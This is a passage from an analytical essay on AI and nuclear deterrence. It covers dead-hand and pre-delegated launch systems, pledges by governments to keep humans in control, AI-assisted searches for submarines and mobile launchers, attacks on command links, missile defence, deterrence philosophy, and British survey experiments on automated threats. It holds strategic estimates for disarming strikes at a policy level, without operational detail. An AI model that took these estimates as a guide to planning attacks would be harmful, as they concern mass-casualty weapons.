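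Suppose the state instead authorises three people in separate places, each as likely as the leader to survive and to fire, and builds a second communication route as good as the first. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one of the three survives and chooses to fire is

1 − (1 − 0.6 × 0.7)³ ≈ 0.80

and the probability that at least one route works is

1 − 0.3² = 0.91

Multiplying these gives a 73 per cent chance that the order is sent and arrives. This brings the chance of retaliation to about 64 per cent, slightly better than the machine with its single route. Neither measure is enough alone, since the extra people would bring the chance to only 49 per cent and the extra route to 33 per cent. A machine with both routes would still do better, at 79 per cent, but the attacker in this example holds back whether people or a machine make the decision.

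Letting each of three people launch nuclear weapons alone also creates three chances of a mutiny or a terrible mistake. Requiring any two of them to agree would prevent one person from starting a war, but it would reduce the chance of retaliation to about 30 per cent. If any two of five people could launch together, the chance would rise to about 55 per cent. So the state can guard against a rogue officer and still deter an attack, but only by trusting more people. They would also need a way to reach each other after the attack, which the calculation leaves out.

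The estimate probably overstates how well pre-delegation would work, because one strike could kill several of the officers, and if one of them saw no point in revenge, others might feel the same. Pre-delegation can also make a crisis more dangerous. Horowitz groups it with launch on warning as a less stable posture that states might adopt if they feared losing a fast conventional war. Pre-delegated authority is safer if it takes effect only after nuclear explosions and a long loss of contact, and expires when contact returns.

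A state that trusts its senior officers can therefore get most of what a dead hand offers without one.

### What governments have promised

Several governments have promised to keep people in control of nuclear launches, but "in control" could mean that a person fires the weapons, checks a machine's advice, or has only switched the machine on.

In 2022 France, Britain and the United States submitted a joint working paper to a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They pledged to "maintain human control and involvement" in every action "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". The word "informing" extends the pledge to warning and intelligence as well as launch, which makes it unusually broad. But Shanahan points out that the paper doesn't mention AI. He adds that an early draft of an American-led declaration on military AI contained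 almost the same language, but the final version leaves out nuclear weapons. Sixty countries have endorsed that declaration.

When Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House statement in Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024). The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported that an official Chinese summary contained a similar statement. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI powered nukes* reported that China had previously resisted making a public declaration. In October 2024, the Biden administration forbade its officials to use AI to get around launch procedures.

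The Lima statement is not binding. It also did not stop any known project, since neither country seemed about to give AI control of its nuclear weapons, according to The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). Singer thinks the two leaders agreed easily because they would never have considered giving AI that control. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, still call the statement a valuable first step, though they describe overall progress towards such commitments as modest.

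Congress put a similar principle into section 1638 of the American defence act for 2025, which declares as national policy that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. That policy would be hard to reconcile with Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode, even if the president had approved every response beforehand. Singer lists the section among laws that prohibit autonomous nuclear decisions, but it is a statement of policy with no penalty, and Congress could change it.

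Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described an agreement, using the administration's term "super intelligence" (SI). He said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and that it "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This wording covers far more than nuclear weapons but does not name them, and Bessent did not define "major".

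China's account differs. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports only Xi's view that the two countries should coordinate on AI risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". It doesn't mention military decisions or any agreement about them. Trump warned at the talks that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Nine days later, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. The Lima statement remains the clearer commitment on nuclear weapons. In September 2026 the two governments also agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

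Many more countries have taken part in votes at the United Nations, but mostly on other weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* concerns autonomous weapons in general. Talks on those weapons in November 2026 ended with an agreement to hold more talks. According to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia, had weakened the text, which left open whether future rules would be legally binding. In late 2025 the General Assembly also adopted a resolution specifically on the risks of AI in nuclear command, but the United States and Russia were among those that voted against it.

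Horowitz counts four nuclear powers that have said they will keep AI out of key nuclear decisions: the United States, China, Britain and France. These are mostly the states with the least reason to break such a promise. The five not on his list, Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, include the state with the most automated system and the two he thinks might be most tempted to automate. He expects states with insecure forces to be less willing to sign such a pledge, because for them the advantages of an automatic trigger may outweigh the risks.

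Even a state that signs could argue that a dead hand complies, because the leader who switches it on has made a human decision to use nuclear weapons under certain conditions. The Lima statement doesn't rule out that reading. A stricter text would require a person to authorise each launch after the attack has begun, and would specify whether a duty officer with no freedom to refuse counts as that person. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) likewise calls for agreements that turn the broad principle into working safeguards.

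### Whether anyone could check

Analysts can count silos and submarines in satellite images, but they can't tell from the images whether a launch requires human action. Horowitz notes that a system's level of autonomy is "not directly observable". Khalin, the retired Russian general, described a bunker in which the automated and automatic modes differ only in whether an operator turns a key. Even if inspectors watched an operator turn it, the crew could change the mode after they left.

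Inspectors would also need access to the most secret part of a country's nuclear forces. Details of how the command bunkers connect to the launchers would show an attacker what to destroy, so a state that fears a strike on its leadership has the strongest reason to keep inspectors out. Test flights would reveal little. American intelligence watched both missiles in Perimeter's 1984 test and saw nothing unusual.

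Governments could still make cheating harder. They could build the launch circuit with a physical gap that only two people turning keys could close, and demonstrate the design to foreign experts away from real bunkers. They could also invite observers to exercises, though none of these measures would rule out a second, hidden circuit.

Horowitz would start with voluntary measures. States could share modern equivalents of permissive action links, the coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, since these improve safety without making the weapons more capable. He admits it is unclear how this would work for AI. He also suggests an agreement on accidents with autonomous systems, modelled on the American-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. Such an agreement would help a government persuade its rival that a malfunction was not an attack, but would not reveal a hidden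 dead hand.

A state that had promised not to automate nuclear retaliation would have to break that promise openly to deter an attacker with an automated system, because a secret system deters nobody. A government might still build one secretly, as the Soviet Union did with Perimeter.

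## Whether the weaker state's forces would survive

An automatic launch order achieves nothing if the attacker has already destroyed the missiles. In the earlier example of a state with 50 warheads, a reliable order deterred the attacker if one warhead in twenty survived, but not if only one in two hundred did. A stronger state with better AI might reduce the surviving share towards one in two hundred. It could also try to block the order or shoot down any missiles the weaker state launched.

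Lalwani and Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that AI would help an attacker with all of these tasks, but probably not enough for a successful first strike on a major nuclear power. Pimpale, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, thinks a large lead in AI could be enough. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* describes a mid-2030s scenario in which AI does most programming and routine office work, and either the United States or China is well ahead of the other in AI. The leading country might then need two to five years to build what a disarming strike requires.

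This debate predates today's AI models. In 2006 the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press calculated that a surprise American attack on Russia's fixed nuclear sites would take 2,890 warheads. In 2017 they argued that better sensors, data analysis and underwater drones were also making hidden weapons easier to find. In 2018 Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of RAND warned that AI could undermine nuclear stability by 2040, partly because a state's belief that its rival could find its weapons might be enough to do so. Newer technical work is a better guide to whether the rival could actually find them.

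### Searching for submarines

Seawater blocks radar and most other electromagnetic signals, so navies search for submarines mainly by sound. With passive sonar, they listen for machinery and propellers without revealing their own position. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) reports that the range of passive sonar seems to be shrinking as submarines get quieter, despite better signal processing. Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and picks up the echo, so it can find even a silent submarine. Pimpale puts its range at roughly 50 to 100 kilometres, but a submarine can hear the pulse from much farther away and leave.

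Other traces are fainter. A steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field, but the distortion fades with the cube of the distance, so doubling the distance cuts it to an eighth. According to Pimpale, ordinary detectors have a range of a few hundred metres, and a Chinese superconducting one from 2017 might reach six kilometres. Satellites with lasers can detect submarines down to about 200 metres, though not through cloud or ice. Radar satellites can sometimes detect the disturbance a submarine makes at the surface, but Stefanick found no evidence that this works reliably against deep, slow submarines in the open ocean.

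AI might combine these faint traces into a detection that no single sensor could make. The main difficulty is false alarms. Suppose the software makes a million decisions an hour and mistakes noise for a submarine once in every 100,000. It would raise 240 false alarms a day while looking for perhaps a dozen real submarines. Less sensitive software would raise fewer false alarms but miss more submarines. Better software improves this trade-off, but it can't fully undo the ocean's distortion of sound.

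The target also moves. If a searcher sweeps an area strip by strip, a submarine may slip into a strip that the searcher has already covered. Let T be the time it takes to sweep the whole area once. A standard formula for the chance of finding a randomly moving target after time t is

1 − e^(−t/T)

The chance is 63 per cent after one full sweep and 95 per cent after three, and it never quite reaches 100.

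The number of drones needed to sweep for a submarine depends on the size of the area it patrols. An underwater drone that travelled at nine kilometres an hour and detected any submarine within five kilometres could sweep about 2,200 square kilometres a day. Sweeping 30 million square kilometres of open ocean once a day would take about 14,000 such drones, but sweeping a patrol zone of 50,000 square kilometres would take only about two dozen.

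American missile submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean. Russian and Chinese ones mostly stay in bastions, waters near home that their own forces can protect. Clark and Walton, writing for the Hudson Institute, describe how both countries have filled these waters with sensors and prepared ships and aircraft to chase intruders or lay dense minefields. An attacker has much less water to search in a bastion, but its drones and submarines have to survive the defences there.

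Stefanick argues mainly that new technology will help the defender more than the attacker. A state can install and maintain sensors more easily near its own coast than near a distant enemy's, so it can use AI to find submarines hunting its own. It can also jam the enemy's sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Stefanick expects the missile submarines of the United States, Russia and China to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

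That forecast depends on states adapting in time, which the Soviet Union did not always do. In the late 1960s and 1970s, the US Navy tracked Soviet submarines with underwater microphones as they passed between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The Soviets later kept their submarines closer to home, but an admiral who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s said the navy could still "know exactly where they were".

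Stefanick's forecast also covers only three large navies. A small nuclear state might have one or two missile submarines operating from a single port. An attacker could wait outside the port and follow them, which is much easier than searching an ocean. The Naval Submarine League describes Sea Hunter, an uncrewed American ship with a range of 10,000 nautical miles, designed to trail a submarine for months. The Soviet navy used to detect pursuers by sending its submarines past friendly ships and sensors, but a small navy has few of either.

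### Searching for mobile launchers

Mobile launchers are easier to find because they are large trucks on land. Radar satellites can detect them at night and through cloud. Satellites with cameras need daylight and clear skies, but can photograph valleys from straight above, including areas that radar misses. Winter-Levy thinks AI is well suited to this search because the United States probably already collects more data than its analysts can study. China also parades its launchers through Beijing, so engineers have plenty of pictures for training software to recognise them. Such software could reduce the area an attacker has to search, and then bomb, by orders of magnitude.

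Commercial radar satellites can already pick out a moving truck, according to Pimpale, but they pass over a given place only about every 30 minutes. Launcher crews can drive between passes and hide while a satellite is overhead. A larger network of satellites could watch continuously, and building one would require no advance in AI. The United States plans to launch the first satellites of such a network in 2028.

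Pimpale describes how the two sides might then respond to each other. The defender covers remote roads with metal mesh to block radar and opaque cloth to block cameras. The attacker develops satellites whose lasers can detect exhaust gases seeping out. The defender seals and ventilates these tunnels, or runs the trucks on electricity. Mesh and cloth would take weeks or months to install, but sealed tunnels would be so expensive that the launchers would lose their main advantage, which is hiding cheaply on ordinary roads.

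The defender can also build decoy launchers and use AI to plan how the real and fake ones move so that the real ones don't stand out. Lalwani cited Geist's argument that AI may improve deception enough to offset better surveillance.

None of this protects a launcher parked at its base. Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in known garrisons in peacetime, so Pimpale thinks an attack without warning has the best chance of success. The attacker would then have to find only the few submarines at sea.

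### From finding a weapon to hitting it

A sighting goes out of date while the attacker's missile is in flight. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and in that time a launcher driving at 50 kilometres an hour could move up to 25 kilometres in any direction, so it could be anywhere in a circle of almost 2,000 square kilometres. A missile from a nearby submarine might arrive in ten minutes, when the circle covers only about 220 square kilometres. Cutting the delay to a third cuts the area to a ninth, because the area grows with the square of the delay. Launchers mostly keep to roads, which reduces the area further.

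Submarines are slower, but they can move in any direction. According to Pimpale, a one-megaton depth charge can destroy a submarine within 3.6 kilometres. At five knots, a submarine could move 4.6 kilometres in half an hour, and four such weapons would cover everywhere it could have gone. If the attacker lost track of the submarine for six hours, covering the area would take about 300 weapons.

An attacker might be able to destroy the weaker state's nuclear forces without using nuclear weapons. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that widespread sensors, AI and precise conventional weapons could together threaten mobile nuclear forces. An armed drone already circling above a road could strike within seconds of finding a launcher. A cautious automated system that fires only after detecting nuclear explosions could therefore fail to retaliate while the weaker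 state loses its whole arsenal.

### Why a small force is more exposed

An attacker has to destroy every weapon at almost the same time, because any that survive may fire back. If the attacker has the same chance of destroying each launcher, and each outcome is independent of the others, its chance of destroying them all depends heavily on how many there are.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance of destroying all 4 | Chance of destroying all 40 | Chance of destroying all 200 |
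|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66% | 1.5% | Almost zero |
| 99% | 96% | 67% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99.6% | 96% | 82% |

An attacker with a 90% chance of destroying each launcher would probably disarm a state with four launchers, but would almost certainly miss at least one if the state had 40. Improvements in AI therefore threaten the smallest forces first.

Decoys help a small state less than they may seem to, because they work by using up the attacker's weapons and the United States has a great many. If the attacker can't tell four real launchers from 36 fakes, it has to attack 40 targets. But if it has enough weapons to do so, its chance of destroying all four real ones is still 66 per cent.

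Politics partly determines how sure an attacker would need to be before striking. Many academics think a first strike makes no sense unless it destroys practically all of the enemy's weapons. American policy has long favoured damage limitation, the idea that destroying most of those weapons is worthwhile because losing two cities is much better than losing twenty. If an attack destroyed 90 per cent of the target's warheads, China would have about 62 left and a state with 50 would have five.

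Nobody could rehearse such an attack on the real targets. Lalwani asked listeners to imagine telling a president that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to trust that the system had identified every decoy, and risk the country's survival on that judgment. Doubt about the system's accuracy also protects a small state, but less, because advisers could check a claim about four launchers much more thoroughly than one about hundreds.

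### Cutting off the launch order

The attacker doesn't have to destroy every weapon if it can stop the crews of the remaining ones from receiving the order to fire. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, point out that nuclear weapons are fairly primitive and aren't networked, so nobody can hack them directly. They think the systems that transmit launch orders may be more vulnerable.

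AI is well suited to hacking, which takes place entirely on computers. Pimpale notes that people already use AI to find software flaws and write programs that exploit them. AI might also help spies identify disgruntled former employees of defence contractors. But defenders can use AI too, and Winter-Levy considers it an open question which side will gain more.

A nuclear command network is probably among a state's best-protected networks. It may have no connection to the internet, in which case an attacker would first have to get its software inside some other way. The Stuxnet virus did this when it reached isolated computers at an Iranian nuclear site. But the defenders may notice the intrusion and either repair the flaw or mistake the intrusion for the start of a nuclear attack. Unlike ordinary hackers, who can fail and try again, an attacker planning a first strike needs its software to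 work at the moment its missiles are due, having tested it only on a copy of the network built from incomplete intelligence. Some of the network may also consist of old equipment that doesn't run ordinary software, or of officers with written orders.

States already combine hacking with surprise attacks. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* notes that the United States has acknowledged using cyber capabilities against Iran's nuclear facilities in 2025 and against Venezuela in January 2026.

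Winter-Levy thinks a cyberattack would be most useful for delaying retaliation while the attacker hunts for the remaining weapons. Killing the leaders could add perhaps ten minutes to the delay, by Pimpale's rough estimate. An automated system could shorten such delays because it doesn't wait for a successor to take over, but it would also be one more system for the attacker to disable.

The attacker can also jam or destroy the links that carry the launch order. Buried cables to missile silos are cheap and hard to cut completely, but mobile launchers and submarines need radio or satellites. American submarines receive orders by very low frequency radio, which can reach them only near the surface. The land transmitters are powerful but easy to hit. The backup aircraft transmit at about a ninth of the power, so Pimpale thinks an enemy could jam their signal.

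A weaker state can use AI to look for flaws in its own network before an enemy finds them, and it can keep a simple backup that doesn't depend on computers. Goldstein and Salib expect frightened governments to go further by giving more people the authority to launch or by building dead-hand systems. They mention a dead-hand system that would fire unless someone cancelled the launch at regular intervals. If an enemy cut communications with that system, it would trigger retaliation instead of preventing it, but an accidental failure such as a broken radio could also trigger a launch.

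### Shooting down what is left

If a first strike destroys most of an arsenal, missile defences only have to stop what is left. But the present American system is small. Pimpale counts 44 interceptors, each with a 55 per cent chance of hitting a warhead. If the United States fired four at each incoming warhead, it would have about a 96 per cent chance of stopping each one. It would run out of interceptors after 11 warheads, and there would be more than a one-in-three chance that at least one of those 11 got through. This assumes that the interceptors fail independently and that the enemy uses no decoys.

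Decoys are a problem for missile defenses because a light balloon follows the same path in space as a heavy warhead. AI could learn to distinguish them by small differences in heat or movement. But its designers would need data from other countries' missile tests, and Winter-Levy points out that those countries could alter their tests to mislead the software. A laser pulse might work better, since it would push a decoy slightly off course but barely move a warhead.

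Interceptors in orbit could hit a missile during its boost phase, before it releases warheads and decoys, but at any given moment most interceptors would be too far away to reach it. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on AI and nuclear deterrence, estimates that reliably stopping a single North Korean Hwasong-18 missile would take more than 1,600 interceptors in orbit. Stopping ten missiles launched together from one place would take roughly ten times as many. A small state could therefore overwhelm the defence by firing many missiles at once from a small area, but grouping them there would make them easier to destroy on the ground.

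Cost estimates for missile defenses vary widely. Winter-Levy mentioned American discussion of spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a shield that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Pimpale thinks AI could help build 100,000 orbital interceptors for about $20 billion, split evenly between the interceptors and their launch. That assumes launch costs fall from $1,600 a kilogram to $100 and each interceptor costs $100,000. At today's launch price, and with interceptors as expensive as those the United States planned in the 1980s, the same system would cost $250 billion to $300 billion. Neither estimate for the orbital system includes replacing interceptors as they wear out.

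Pimpale's broader argument in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) concerns the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what one side pays for a weapon with what the other pays to counter it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the defender must spend ten times as much as the attacker to keep up. In Pimpale's scenario, AI cuts the stronger state's price per interceptor to $100,000 while the weaker state still pays $1 million per missile. Building more missiles would then bankrupt the weaker state first. The argument depends on AI making hardware cheap to manufacture as well as to design, which Pimpale considers one of the largest uncertainties.

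Even a mediocre defence could matter against a small force. Suppose a first strike leaves 4 per cent of the warheads, and the defence has an 80 per cent chance of stopping each one launched. A state that began with 50 warheads would have two left, with a 36 per cent chance of getting at least one through. A state that began with 620 would have about 25 left, and its chance would be over 99 per cent.

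A weaker state could avoid missile defences by using nuclear torpedoes or smuggling a bomb into the enemy's country. Goldstein and Salib describe an even more desperate option, in which a state threatens to detonate a hidden stockpile on its own territory and cause a nuclear winter. A state with a few dozen warheads might not have enough for that threat to work.

### The race between finding and hiding

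*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* acknowledges many of these obstacles but reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. It argues that a state probably couldn't destroy every enemy weapon in one strike, but that a partly successful strike combined with a partly successful defence could plausibly be enough. It says nuclear weapons mainly give a state time, which the state can't use to keep its forces safe unless it has strong AI of its own. The essay predicts that China will keep its deterrent because it has its own AI industry, while Russia will fall behind economically until it is vulnerable to political collapse. It describes smaller nuclear states as the easiest to disarm.

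Winter-Levy reduces the disagreement to whether AI progress becomes a military advantage faster than the threatened state adapts. Pimpale's estimates are less favourable to the attacker than the overall conclusion suggests. The attacker would need two to four years to build the satellites and drones for finding submarines, and three to five years to build effective missile defences. The weaker state could cover its launcher routes with mesh within months. New submarines would take it at least five to seven years, even with very advanced AI, but it could change where its existing ones patrol. It would also have time to react, because nobody can hide thousands of interceptors in orbit for long.

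A rival may not be able to see software improve. If the United States got much better at analysing the pictures and signals it already collects, the weaker state might not discover that its hiding places no longer worked. The improvement could also come quickly. Pimpale expects AI to speed up work on software far more than on hardware, and thinks new satellites would still take at least a year or two.

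For a small nuclear state, the more immediate danger is that an enemy secretly learns where its few launchers are. Since the state can't wait for proof that this has happened, it would have to move the launchers more often, at irregular times, and build many more shelters than it has launchers. But every extra journey with a live warhead risks an accident and gives satellites another chance to spot the launcher.

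## Whether the attacker would believe the threat

Even if some of the weaker state's weapons survive an attack and could reach the attacker's cities, the attacker may doubt that anyone would fire them. The threat of retaliation would already have failed to prevent the attack, and carrying it out would save nobody and probably provoke a second, larger attack.

Some invented payoffs show the problem. After an attack, the weaker state loses 60 if it doesn't retaliate and 100 if it does, because the stronger state then destroys its cities as well. The attacker gains 50 if the weaker state doesn't retaliate and loses 100 if it does. Survivors who care only about their country's future prefer a loss of 60 to a loss of 100, so they don't retaliate. An attacker who predicts this expects to gain 50, so the threat doesn't deter it.

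The threat to retaliate is hardest to believe after a limited attack. A country that has lost only its leaders and most of its missiles still has millions of people to protect, whereas one that has lost its cities has little left to lose. A careful attacker would therefore spare the cities, and might warn the survivors that it will strike them if they launch anything. A small nuclear state is especially vulnerable to this pressure because its enemy would still have most of its own arsenal after the first attack.

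Real survivors might retaliate anyway, out of anger or duty, or because they had orders. The threat can deter an attacker who isn't certain they would. If the harm from retaliation would be a hundred times what the attacker hopes to gain, a chance of just over 1 per cent is enough to make the expected harm greater than the gain. Doubts about the survivors' willingness to retaliate matter more when the attacker has a lot to gain, or when it already expects few weapons to survive.

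### Schelling's answers

The American economist Thomas Schelling, whose books of the 1960s shaped the theory of deterrence, thought a state could make such a threat believable by giving up some of its freedom to choose. Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, credits him with showing that a person trying to deter another may benefit from being irrational, having fewer options or knowing less.

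The usual illustration is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and whoever swerves loses. Each pair of numbers below gives driver A's payoff and then driver B's.

| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| A swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| A goes straight | 1, −1 | −100, −100 |

Let q be A's estimate of the chance that B will go straight. Going straight then gives A an average payoff of 1 − 101q, and swerving gives −q. These are equal when q is 0.01, so A should swerve if q is any higher. B can convince A that it will go straight by throwing its steering wheel out of the window where A can see it. Only A can then prevent a crash by swerving. This fails if A isn't looking, and both drivers die if A has just thrown out its own wheel.

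Schelling also described "the threat that leaves something to chance", for cases in which no sane leader would carry out the threat on purpose. Schwartz and Horowitz retell his example of two mountain climbers tied together. One climber can't convincingly threaten to jump, because the fall would kill them both. But moving closer to the edge makes a slip more likely, and the other climber may give in to end the danger. Both share the risk, so the one who will accept more of it tends to win. This may favour a weaker state fighting for its survival.

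Governments have used milder versions of both methods by staking their reputations on public threats, keeping missiles on high alert and giving officers the authority to launch. Somebody still has to decide to fire, though, unless there is an accident.

### Whether a rational state could mean it

Philosophers have argued over whether a state could sincerely intend to retaliate if it knew that retaliation would be pointless or wrong. Kavka imagined a nation that believes only a sincere threat will prevent a nuclear attack, because spies or leaks would probably expose a bluff. The nation also knows that retaliating would kill millions of innocent people and might produce enough fallout to end the human race.

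Kavka argued that this nation would be right to form the intention to retaliate, even though retaliating would be wrong, because the intention would very likely prevent a terrible crime, with only a small risk of leading to another. His conclusion contradicts a principle that most moral philosophers had taken for granted, that it is wrong to intend what you know to be wrong.

But a rational and moral leader may be unable to form the intention to retaliate. According to Kavka, a rational intention to do something must rest on reasons for doing it, and this leader has conclusive reasons against retaliating. Vowing to retaliate anyway is only an attempt to form the intention.

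Kavka later illustrated the difficulty with a puzzle about a toxin that makes you ill for a day. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. You get the money before the afternoon, so by then you will have no reason to drink the toxin. Since you know this tonight, it is hard to see how you could intend to drink it.

The philosopher David Gauthier held that if it is rational to adopt a policy of retaliation, it is also rational to follow it when deterrence fails. In *Retaliation Rationalized*, MacIntosh (1991) explains that Gauthier started from cases in which an agent does best by intending an action but not by performing it. With the payoffs above, suppose that a firm policy of retaliation cuts the chance of an attack from 20 per cent to 2 per cent. The expected loss is then 0.2 × 60 = 12 without the policy and 0.02 × 100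 = 2 with it. In *Nuclear Intentions*, Dworkin (1985) takes a similar position on whether such threats are permissible, arguing that if a threat is legitimate, carrying it out needs no separate justification.

David Lewis disagreed in *Devil's Bargains*, where he judged the intention and the action separately. A good reason to threaten retaliation is not a good reason to kill millions if the threat fails. Gauthier retreated in the 1990s, writing in *Assure and Threaten* that his argument sometimes departed significantly from his 1984 paper. MacIntosh later described the revised theory as one that still supports keeping promises to cooperate but no longer supports carrying out threats of retaliation. Someone who keeps a promise can still be better off than if they had never made it, but a state that carries out a failed threat is worse off than if it had never threatened.

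An attacker needs to know only how likely retaliation is, so it doesn't have to settle any of this. The game theorists Brams and Kilgour thought Gauthier's calculation made sense only if a commitment made in advance ensured that the state would carry out the threat. A machine could provide that commitment without anyone having to sincerely intend to retaliate.

### The choices that remain with people

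An automated system that nobody can stop removes the survivors' choice between a loss of 60 and a loss of 100. But *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2026) points out that people still have to design the system, switch it on and decide not to use any override it has. Each of these decisions gives the attacker a different reason to doubt the threat.

The designers might quietly make the system hold back after a limited strike, or require so much evidence that it rarely fires. A leader with a working system might leave it off, for fear of an accident or of losing control. Switching it on is still an easier decision than ordering retaliation, because the leader accepts a small risk of disaster in the hope of preventing a war, rather than choosing a certain disaster.

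An override makes the threat less believable because a surviving leader must again choose between losing 60 and losing 100. The attacker can offer to spare the cities if the leader stops the machine. If only the top leadership can use the override, killing them removes that choice and makes retaliation more likely, so the attacker would do better to leave somebody alive to negotiate with. Leaving out the override makes the threat more believable, but then nobody can stop a mistaken launch.

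Semi-automatic retaliation commits the state less firmly than full automation, because an officer in a bunker can still refuse to launch. An attacker counting on human restraint could hope that the officer would refuse, though an isolated officer who has trained for years to launch may be less likely to hesitate than a president.

### Three experiments on automated threats

Schwartz and Horowitz ran three survey experiments in Britain to test whether automation makes a nuclear threat more convincing. In their scenario, set in 2030, the war in Ukraine ended in 2025, Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and Russia has invaded Estonia, which Britain must help defend as a fellow member of NATO. Putin publicly threatens that if NATO attacks the Russian troops there with missiles or aircraft, Russia will immediately fire one or more nuclear weapons at military or civilian targets in Britain and other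 parts of Europe.

In one version, Putin would make the final decision on whether to launch. In the other, a computer would make it, because Putin announces that Russia's AI systems will launch automatically if its early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence confirm that Putin has given the order, and in the automated version they also confirm that the system is on.

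The first experiment, in September 2023, surveyed 800 members of the public, each of whom read only one of these two versions. The second, in February 2024, surveyed about 1,060. It left out the sentences stating whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision, because a real system might include an override. This made the two versions more alike and an effect harder to find.

The third experiment, in October 2024, used the milder wording with 117 members of parliament (MPs). Because the group was small, each MP read both versions, in random order. The table compares the automated threat with the one Putin controlled.

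| | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference (39.1% against 38.5%) |
| Willingness to defy the threat | Lower | No significant difference | About 9 points lower |
| Expected chance of a mistaken launch | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

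Automation clearly affected what the public believed, but it had less effect on what people wanted Britain to do. In the first survey, 20 per cent strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9 per cent for the non-automated one. Even so, between 42 and 47 per cent supported defying Putin's threats. In the second survey, opposition to defying the automated threat was again higher, but the difference could have been due to chance.

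The automated threat made no significant difference to how dangerous people thought Russia was, how much military spending they supported or how strongly they opposed nuclear disarmament. Schwartz and Horowitz had also expected it to increase all three. They suggest that any explicit nuclear threat had already pushed opinion so far that automation could add little.

The MPs are the most interesting group because they are closest to real decision-makers. They thought Russia equally likely to carry out either threat, but support for defying the automated one was about nine percentage points lower. If automation made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large only about 2 per cent of the time. But nine points among 117 MPs is only ten or eleven people, so the result needs repeating with a larger group.

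Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations for why these MPs backed down without finding the threat more believable. The MPs may have been less sure of their judgment of the automated threat, because the technology is new and nobody can bargain with a computer as they can with a person. That uncertainty could be enough to make them back down when nuclear war is at stake. Or they may have thought an unprecedented automated threat would be a better excuse to give voters. If the second explanation is right, automation would not help much against an attacker that plans in secret and has no public promise to abandon.

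Making the nuclear threat explicit had a larger effect on the MPs' beliefs than automating it. *Out of the Loop*, the 2025 draft of Schwartz and Horowitz's study, also reports responses to a vague warning from Putin that didn't mention nuclear weapons. The MPs put the chance of nuclear use at 34.3 per cent on average after that warning, and at 38.5 per cent after the explicit threat that left Putin in control. Automating the explicit threat added less than one percentage point. In the first public survey, 35 per cent thought Russian nuclear use more likely than not after the vague warning, and 56 per cent did after an explicit threat, automated or not.

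In their August 2026 article, Schwartz and Horowitz write that automation made the public "over 13 percentage points" more likely to believe the threat, based on responses from more than 1,000 people. The figure in the published study is 12.3 points, from the 800 people in the first survey. The larger sample suggests that the article uses the second survey. The increase for MPs is nine points in both the article and the study. In the article, they call changes of this size "meaningful but modest".

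### From an aggressor's threat to self-defence

These experiments don't test whether a dead hand would protect a weaker state. In the scenario, Russia is the aggressor, has a much larger nuclear arsenal than Britain, and uses the threat to keep what it has seized. The trigger is a conventional military response by NATO, so carrying out the threat would mean starting a nuclear war. A weaker state's dead hand would respond to an attack on its own territory, and in the cautious version it would do so only after nuclear explosions.

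The effect could be smaller in self-defence, because most people already find it believable that a country would answer a nuclear attack with nuclear weapons, so there is less doubt for a machine to remove. It could also be larger, because an attacker planning a decapitation strike expects to kill the person who would order retaliation. The experiments did not test doubts about whether Putin would be able to fire, only about whether he would be willing to, because he was alive and in command in both versions of the scenario.

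The respondents in Schwartz and Horowitz's study knew that the system was real, because the scenario told them that two intelligence services had confirmed it. Schwartz and Horowitz chose this design to compare both threats in a strong form, and they leave the effect of uncertainty to later research. A more direct test would ask officials from a powerful state whether they would strike a small nuclear state that claimed to have a dead hand, and would vary the evidence for the claim.

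### How a state could prove it has a dead hand

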